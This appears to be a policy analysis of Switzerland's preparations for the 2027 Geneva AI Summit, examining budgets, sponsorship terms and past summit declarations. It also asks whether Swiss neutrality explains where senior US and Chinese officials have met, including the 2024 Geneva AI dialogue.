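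The Federal Council put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of overall coordination in August. DETEC leads the preparations, working with the FDFA and the economics and education department, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Gianotti's tasks include attracting high-level participants. She led CERN, a laboratory where American and Chinese physicists worked on the same experiments. That experience is useful, though governments decide whether to attend the summit.

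India remains a partner as the previous host. Parmelin said the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028 and will also help with the Geneva summit, according to ThePrint's *Switzerland to host next edition of AI summit* (2026). Neither government is known to have a particular role in bringing the United States and China together.

DETEC and the FDFA proposed a meeting of ministers rather than heads of state and government, mainly to save money. They estimated that protecting and looking after leaders would add several million francs to the cost. They admitted that a ministerial summit would probably get less attention, but thought the loss would be smaller for Switzerland than for a country with a powerful president.

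In August the government put the cost of the main event at around CHF 6 million. Britain spent about CHF 43 million on the Bletchley Park summit and France about CHF 11 million on the Paris summit, according to the departments' figures. The Swiss draft budget of December 2025 included CHF 600,000 for security, with a third each for protecting ministers and for cybersecurity. It did not cover a visit like Vice-President Vance's to the Paris summit, which would presumably need much more protection.

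DETEC offered CHF 2 million and the FDFA about CHF 1.4 million in staff and services. By December 2025, cantons, companies, foundations and universities had promised another CHF 2.5 million. The sponsorship terms then gave anyone who paid at least CHF 250,000 a speaker on a panel in the official programme. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported that the government has since promised that sponsors will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political results. A panel seat may not break that promise, but it lets a company pay to be heard by ministers. The terms may have changed since December 2025.

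### What the priorities leave for safety

The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its first official priority is AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its second is the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

The second priority leaves a little room for the risks that American and Chinese officials have discussed. "Safe use" most naturally describes how a hospital or bank uses a finished product, while the danger that a developer will lose control of an advanced model begins earlier, when the company trains and tests it. However, OFCOM, the Swiss communications office, describes the priorities as deliberately open so that the organisers can respond to new developments. They could add a session on testing advanced models or reporting incidents without changing either priority.

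At a forum in Bern on 15 September, Rösti described the summit's main aim as showing that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He treated trust as the government's part of the programme and said that no country could answer the open questions about regulation on its own.

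Others in Switzerland have described a more ambitious purpose. Fondation pour Genève (2026) wrote in its September newsletter that Switzerland hoped to make those caught up in the AI race see reason. *Genf als Bühne*, Lombardini's introduction to an interview with Ambassador Schneider, describes Switzerland's goal as being a fair mediator between the great power blocs. Schneider was more careful in New Delhi, where he said that the Swiss would "only be the facilitators" and would start with subjects on which countries already shared a vision. That approach would favour access to AI and training over military AI or chips.

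Parmelin added two themes in New Delhi. He wanted the summit to address AI and international law, and he urged smaller countries to organise so that the technology's future would not lie "in a few hands of big powers", according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The international law theme could lead the summit to discuss autonomous weapons and civilian protection, on which Geneva has long experience. But two days of talks between ministers are unlikely to overcome American and Chinese resistance to strict new rules on such weapons.

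The appeal to smaller countries also affects Switzerland's position as a neutral host. Katharina Frey, an adviser on AI at the FDFA, said the name "Geneva AI Summit" reflected Swiss "core values of neutrality", according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). Switzerland can treat the United States and China equally while siding with small states against the dominance of both. Neither government has publicly objected to this, but this kind of neutrality differs from the discretion Swiss officials showed in May 2024.

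### The American and Chinese record

Each of the four earlier summits ended with a declaration that governments could choose to endorse. None of these texts was legally binding.

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Vice-President Kamala Harris attended; endorsed | A vice-minister of science attended; endorsed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Took part; endorsed | Joined the ministers' session; did not endorse |
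| Paris, February 2025 | Vance attended; did not endorse | Vice-premier Zhang Guoqing attended; endorsed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Michael Kratsios led the delegation; endorsed | Took part; endorsed |

The United States and China endorsed a common text at both the Bletchley Park and New Delhi summits. Britain is a close American ally and India has a long-running border dispute with China, so China did not need a neutral host to sign. The Seoul summit opened a week after the Geneva dialogue, but China did not join its declarations. The dialogue evidently did not make China more willing to join a text largely from the United States and its partners.

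The subject of a declaration did not determine whether the United States accepted it either. The Bletchley declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and the United States and China both accepted it. The Paris declaration was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the Trump administration, then three weeks old, refused it. In New Delhi, the administration endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary cooperation, despite Kratsios's objections to global governance. It seems willing to accept general statements as long as they do not suggest that an international body might enforce them.

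Judging by the record, both countries will probably send delegations to Geneva, though perhaps not senior ones. Both might also endorse a short declaration about innovation and trust. A declaration that stressed Parmelin's themes of international law and a check on the big powers would please many smaller states, but the United States could refuse to sign it, as it did in Paris. Swiss negotiators may have to give up those themes to get an American signature.

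If the United States and China both signed a summit declaration, it would do little to reduce AI risk between them. The Bletchley declaration gave the two governments no procedure for warning each other about an accident. A private meeting during the summit between Bessent and He Lifeng, who now run the bilateral AI talks, could achieve more. Both have the right rank for a ministerial event, but the two governments mostly sent vice-presidents or science and technology officials to the earlier summits.

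### Advice and criticism from within Switzerland

There is little sign of organised opposition to the summit from Swiss parties or campaign groups. The most detailed criticism comes from a spring 2026 consultation by the conference GenAI Zürich and the ICT4Peace Foundation, which works on technology and conflict. They held a meeting of 42 invited people on 1 April and collected 55 written submissions. Their report, *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), summarises the answers without naming respondents.

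Many contributors were frustrated with summits that produce principles but no practical follow-up. They asked for things people could use afterwards, such as audit templates, training material and pilot projects. Some feared a "dog and pony show", and others wanted to know how the organisers would set the agenda and choose the guests.

Contributors disagreed about the value of Swiss neutrality. Most considered it one of the country's main strengths, but some argued that Switzerland's credibility came from its institutions, such as its financial regulator and federal system. One contributor thought a neutral host had to engage China actively, because avoiding the divide between Washington and Beijing would make its neutrality less believable. Several others preferred to start with subjects many countries agreed on and leave the divisive ones for later. This approach is easier, but it would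 postpone most of the important issues between the United States and China.

Contributors' smaller proposals included common formats for reporting AI incidents, which might help with the US–China incident channel. If companies and regulators in many countries already used a format, American and Chinese officials could start from it when deciding what to report, without either having to accept the other's draft.

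These critics were mostly friendly. Swiss officials helped to moderate the April meeting, and nearly everyone who sent a submission wanted to help prepare the summit. The invited participants included employees of Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but nobody from a Chinese institution. If the organisers hope to attract both the US and China, they will need to consult more widely.

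### Preparations by December 2026

The government has been promoting preparatory events under the name "Road to Geneva". One, held in Lausanne in late September, covered digital sovereignty, security and AI governance, according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The business association digitalswitzerland is coordinating a national AI action plan to get Swiss companies and public bodies to adopt AI responsibly. In *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva*, it calls the plan the central Swiss contribution to the summit.

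As of 5 December, the organisers were not known to have published a detailed programme or a list of invited governments. Neither the US nor the Chinese government was known to have said whether it would attend or whom it would send. Under the departments' draft timetable, working groups were to start planning the programme in September 2026 and could prepare declarations or agreements before the summit. DETEC was to report on progress to the Federal Council by the end of the year.

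## What Swiss neutrality contributed

People who credit Swiss neutrality with bringing American and Chinese officials to Geneva may mean Switzerland's neutral status, the city's diplomatic facilities, or the convenience of meeting in a third country. Each of these reasons would favor different meeting places, so the cities where the two governments have met since 2021 give some idea of which mattered, although there have been few meetings.

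### What each explanation predicts

The United States and China are not at war, so the law of neutrality gives them no reason to prefer a neutral host. A host's reputation for impartiality might still matter to them. If it mattered much, they would choose neutral countries more often than chance would suggest, especially when relations were bad, and China would avoid US allies. Both would also lose interest in a neutral host that took sides in another dispute.

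Geneva's facilities would not give the two governments a reason to meet in another city. If its diplomatic missions and experienced officials were the main attraction, American and Chinese delegations would choose Geneva over Zurich or Vienna and keep coming back.

If the United States and China chose venues for convenience, they would meet wherever their officials already had other business, regardless of the host's alliances. They would also stop meeting in third countries once it became easy to visit each other's capitals.

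Geneva fits all of these explanations, so other cities are more useful for telling them apart. Zurich is in a neutral country but has few of Geneva's diplomatic missions, and Rome is easy to reach but is in a NATO country.

### Where senior officials have met since 2021

The table lists meetings in third countries between the two governments' top foreign policy or economic officials, excluding the trade rounds. It also leaves out talks at multilateral summits, such as those in Lima, because the summit hosts chose the cities for other reasons.

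| Date | City or country | Officials | Host's position | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2021 | Zurich | Sullivan and Yang Jiechi | Neutral | First talks in person since a public quarrel in Alaska |
| 14 March 2022 | Rome | Sullivan and Yang Jiechi | NATO member | Follow-up to the presidents' video meeting |
| June 2022 | Luxembourg | Sullivan and Yang Jiechi | NATO member | Follow-up to a phone call |
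| 18 January 2023 | Zurich | Janet Yellen and Liu He | Neutral | Their first meeting in person |
| May 2023 | Vienna | Sullivan and Wang Yi | Neutral | Their first talks after the balloon incident |
| September 2023 | Malta | Sullivan and Wang Yi | Neutral | Continuation of the Vienna talks |
| January 2024 | Bangkok | Sullivan and Wang Yi | US treaty ally | Follow-up to Woodside |

Yang Jiechi was China's top diplomat before Wang Yi. Yellen was US Treasury secretary, and Liu He was the vice-premier who preceded He Lifeng in economic talks with Washington. Austria and Malta are neutral under their own laws, although both belong to the European Union.

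Four of the seven meetings took place in neutral countries and three in countries allied to the United States. No non-aligned country hosted one, although such countries often host multilateral summits, which the table excludes. China did not refuse to meet on allied territory, as the later trade rounds in London, Madrid and elsewhere confirmed.

None of the seven meetings took place in Geneva, which is evidence against the idea that its facilities attract American and Chinese officials. In 2021, Sullivan and Yang met at a Zurich airport hotel, according to Euronews. Two senior officials with a few aides may not need Geneva's facilities. The AI dialogue and the first trade round, both of which involved larger teams, were held in Geneva.

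Convenience explains at least one of the Zurich meetings. Yellen and Liu talked for more than two and a half hours while delegates were gathering 150 km away in Davos for the World Economic Forum (Sennett, 2023, *Top US and China officials vow to enhance communication*). The US Treasury's *READOUT* (2023) explains the meeting as a result of an earlier summit between Biden and Xi in Bali, but gives no reason for choosing Zurich.

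Neutral countries still hosted more than their share. Including the Geneva dialogue and the trade rounds, the two governments met 12 times in Europe, six of them in neutral countries and six in NATO members. About thirty European countries belong to NATO, while only a handful are neutral. This comparison exaggerates the effect of neutrality, because a few well-connected cities would have attracted most of these meetings anyway, but that does not easily explain the whole difference.

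Five of the six meetings in neutral countries started new talks or repaired a break in relations. Sullivan and Yang met in Zurich after their public argument in Alaska, and Yellen and Liu met there for the first time. Sullivan and Wang met in Vienna three months after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Geneva hosted the first official AI talks and the first round of tariff talks. The meetings in Rome, Luxembourg and Bangkok, and all the later trade rounds in third countries, continued talks that had already started.

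This pattern suggests that neutral ground is most useful when two governments have not yet settled into a routine. But the pattern appeared only after 15 meetings were sorted by hand, and some could go in either group. For example, the London trade round followed a bitter dispute over whether both sides were keeping the Geneva truce, so it could count as a meeting to repair relations that was held in a NATO country.

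The 2021 Zurich meeting between Jake Sullivan and Yang Jiechi is the best single example. It lasted six hours and may have eased relations more than anything else since Biden became president, according to Axios' *Zurich meeting brings rare sign of U.S.-China thaw* (2021). The White House regarded it as a "model" for future talks, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Yang Jiechi Meets with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021) also describes it as constructive. But the main difference from the earlier talks in Alaska may have been privacy rather than the Swiss location, and Sullivan and Yang next met in Rome.

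### Sanctions and the quarrel with Moscow

The dispute over Swiss neutrality began in earnest in 2022, when Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia. It did so after a brief hesitation and under international pressure, according to Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative*. That August Switzerland offered to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow and Russia's in Kyiv. Russia refused. According to Cyprus Mail (2022), its foreign ministry spokesman said Switzerland had "lost its status of a neutral state" and could not act as an intermediary.

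Moscow has not applied this rule consistently. Switzerland has represented Russian interests in Georgia since 2009, and was still doing so after the refusal. In February 2026 a Russian delegation came to Geneva for two days of American-brokered talks with Ukraine. The second day ended after two hours (Ford and Kapoor, *Ukraine updates*, 2026), but the Russians did not blame the location. The head of the Ukrainian delegation thanked Switzerland for organising the meeting (European Pravda, *New round of Ukraine-US-Russia peace talks begins in Switzerland*, 2026).

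By September 2026 Russia had hardened its position again. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had suggested the United Arab Emirates, Turkey or Switzerland for the next round of talks. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, replied that little remained of Swiss neutrality and that the Swiss government's actions had ruled out Geneva as a neutral venue (Ananeva, 2026, *В МИД сообщили, рассматривают ли Швейцарию как площадку для диалога по Украине*).

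Switzerland had already adopted sanctions when the Russians came in February, so sanctions alone cannot explain why they refused to return in September. Moscow seems to treat its objection partly as a way of punishing Switzerland, and to set it aside when a meeting is useful. The refusal is still a loss for Switzerland, because a host can only help if both parties are willing to come.

The Swiss Federal Council acknowledged in its annual foreign policy report, the *Aussenpolitischer Bericht 2024*, that other governments' perceptions of Switzerland's position on Ukraine and the Middle East increasingly affect where conferences take place. It considered itself only partly on course to strengthen International Geneva that year, citing global polarisation and strong competition over digital matters. These comments concern conferences in general, but they are unusually frank for a government that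 promotes Geneva as neutral ground.

### The neutrality vote and the Swiss reply

Critics of the sanctions tried to make neutrality stricter through the Neutrality Initiative, which would have banned most cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be attacked. In September 2026, voters rejected it by more than two to one, and every canton voted against it. Pro Switzerland had collected the signatures with support from the hard right, and opponents called the proposal "pro-Russian", according to New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026). Swissinfo's analysis attributes the defeat partly to doubts about the supporters' motives, so the result does not show that the Swiss have become less attached to neutrality.

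Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis made the same point after the vote, saying that Switzerland would remain neutral and continue to decide on economic sanctions case by case. At the start of the campaign, according to the Swiss government, he had defended this flexibility as a source of strength because it allowed neutrality to adapt to new challenges. The Swiss government's *Neutrality Initiative* also argues that sanctions support the international order and are compatible with neutrality.

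The reply is convincing on the law but less so on reputation, because foreign governments cannot easily predict what Switzerland will do if it decides each case separately. Supporters of the initiative had a point, because a fixed rule would have been easier to rely on. But it would also have angered the United States and the EU, whose trust Switzerland needs as much as Russia's.

Demand for Switzerland's diplomatic services continued in 2024, when it received three new mandates to support mediation or dialogue. It also took on three new protecting-power mandates, all involving Ecuador's disputes with Mexico and Venezuela. Governments outside the war in Ukraine evidently still trusted it, although disputes in Latin America are a much easier test of that trust than a confrontation between the United States and China.

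### Tariffs and chips

The United States has put more direct pressure on Switzerland than Russia has. Hosting the American and Chinese negotiators at Villa Saladin did not protect Swiss exporters. In August 2025, three months after those talks, the Trump administration imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, which it agreed in November to reduce to 15%.

This kind of pressure may make it harder for a country to appear impartial. The United States accounts for about 17% of Swiss foreign trade, according to the Federal Council, while the entire BRICS group, which includes China, Russia, India and Brazil, accounts for around 12%. China could reasonably worry that Washington had more influence over Bern than Beijing did. However, no Chinese official has publicly made this complaint about the talks, and Switzerland has also been negotiating with China to update their free trade agreement.

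US chip rules treated Switzerland less favourably than many of its neighbours. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that gave 18 allies and partners nearly free access to advanced AI chips and set limits for most other countries. Switzerland was not among the 18. Neutrality alone cannot explain its exclusion, because Ireland is also neutral and was on the list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would abandon the rule, just before companies had to comply.

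A more awkward possibility for a host of AI talks is that Switzerland could help enforce American restrictions. The Federal Council wrote in its 2024 report that rivalry over AI was pressing Switzerland to define its position carefully between the American, Chinese and European technology blocs. It was considering taking an active part in the Multilateral Action on Sensitive Technologies, an international group that works to protect such technologies. According to the Swiss government, Swiss and American officials had also discussed export controls and cooperation on sanctions.

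Switzerland can discuss export controls without adopting them, and the Federal Council also wrote that Switzerland, unlike the United States, China and the EU, did not single out critical technologies for special treatment. But if Switzerland joined the American controls on chips, China would have a much stronger reason to object to Geneva than it has now, because Switzerland would be taking sides in the dispute that dominated the 2024 talks.

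### What Beijing and Washington have said

Neither government has publicly explained how Swiss neutrality affected its choice of Geneva for the AI talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which announced the meeting for China, mentions Geneva only as the location. The two governments' later readouts do the same.

Chinese state media have not joined Russia's attack on Swiss neutrality, at least in their coverage of the September vote. Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) quotes Cassis's defence of the result and a range of Swiss newspapers, and adds no criticism, even though the initiative would have benefited China. It would have tied Swiss sanctions on warring states to UN decisions, which China can veto in the Security Council. The result leaves Switzerland free to impose sanctions on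 China in a future war, for example over Taiwan.

China's behaviour is a better guide than a news report to whether sanctions on Russia damaged Switzerland's reputation in Beijing. Switzerland, Austria and Malta had all adopted sanctions before Chinese officials met Americans in Zurich, Vienna and Malta in 2023. Chinese officials also went to Geneva in 2024 and 2025, so any damage was not enough to keep them away.

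The United States had even less reason to object, since it wanted other countries to sanction Russia. It has also kept using Switzerland for difficult talks, including those with Iran and between Russia and Ukraine in 2026. Washington may value Switzerland more as a reliable partner that opponents are still willing to visit than as a country that treats everyone alike.

### Switzerland's known roles in 2024

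Besides providing a venue, a host can carry messages, shape the agenda, supply experts and arrange follow-up. There is little evidence that Switzerland played any of these additional roles in the Geneva dialogue.

| Role | What the public evidence shows | Did Switzerland fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Room | The delegations met in a hotel, and nobody has said who booked it | Unproven |
| Messages | Sullivan and Wang made the arrangements directly | No known role |
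| Agenda | China said the two sides had agreed the topics | No known role |
| Expertise | Neither government named a Swiss participant | No known role |
| Follow-up | Sullivan and Wang discussed a second round in Beijing | No known role |

Beyond these roles, Switzerland presumably admitted and protected the delegates, as any host would have done.

Swiss officials had two natural opportunities to offer Geneva as a venue, but there is no public record that they did. China's premier, Li Qiang, visited Bern in January 2024, shortly before Sullivan and Wang met in Bangkok. On 17 April, less than a month before the Geneva dialogue, American and Swiss officials discussed digital foreign policy among other subjects, according to the Swiss government's *State Secretary Alexandre Fasel leads third strategic partnership dialogue*. Washington and Beijing could also have asked for help through their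 embassies in Bern.

The Swiss government's accounts give little reason to suspect that Switzerland played a large hidden role. Its May 2025 article on good offices lists that month's trade talks alongside the 1954 Indochina peace conference and the 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, but does not mention the AI dialogue, held only a year earlier. The good offices section of the 2024 foreign policy report does not mention the dialogue either, though it says that Switzerland hosted talks on eight conflicts or disputes that year.

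The simplest explanation for the omission is that Switzerland had done too little to claim credit for the talks. A government keen to advertise Geneva as a place for AI diplomacy would otherwise have had good reason to mention the first official AI talks between the United States and China. But discretion or the delegates' modest rank could also explain the omission, and neither text claims to list every meeting.

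### The case for neutrality

Swiss neutrality may have helped by making Geneva easy to agree on. No rule set who should host the first official AI talks, and meeting in Switzerland meant neither government had to travel to the other's country. They had gone to neutral countries for other first meetings, so the choice would have been familiar.

This argument does not require Switzerland to have done more than host the talks, since a reputation built up over many years can be useful by itself. It also fits American officials' efforts to lower expectations beforehand, since a meeting in a third country would have looked more like routine business than a state visit. Geneva was also familiar to the Chinese government, whose representatives had negotiated there over Indochina in 1954, when few Western governments recognised the People's Republic.

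The later move away from Geneva is consistent with the argument that neutrality helped to start the talks in 2024. By September 2026 the negotiators and the presidents were meeting regularly, so their governments no longer needed a neutral place to begin. On this view, neutrality could not give either side a reason to continue the talks.

### The case against it

The Woodside summit that produced the AI dialogue also led to military talks. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* shows Chinese defence officials at the Pentagon on 9 January 2024, four months before the AI delegations met. Military matters were at least as sensitive as AI, so if Chinese officers could meet Americans there, Chinese diplomats could have discussed AI in Washington. The comparison is imperfect because the military talks revived an older series, while the AI dialogue was new. But it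 shows that neutral ground was not essential, even when relations were only beginning to recover.

The two governments had also prepared the dialogue without using a neutral venue, meeting in California, Bangkok and Beijing. The first AI talks under the new trade mechanism took place in New York, which is the clearest exception to the pattern of holding first meetings at neutral venues.

The United States and China could have chosen Geneva for practical reasons alone, such as the missions both countries have there. Swiss neutrality had no visible effect on what the delegates said, since each side brought its own complaints.

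Neutrality is less likely to have influenced the content of the talks or the months of preparation than the choice of city. It plausibly did affect that choice, mainly because earlier first meetings were held in Zurich and Vienna. Even so, it was probably a convenience that saved the two governments an argument over who should travel. An official who arranged the meeting could settle the question by revealing which other cities the organisers considered and who turned them down.
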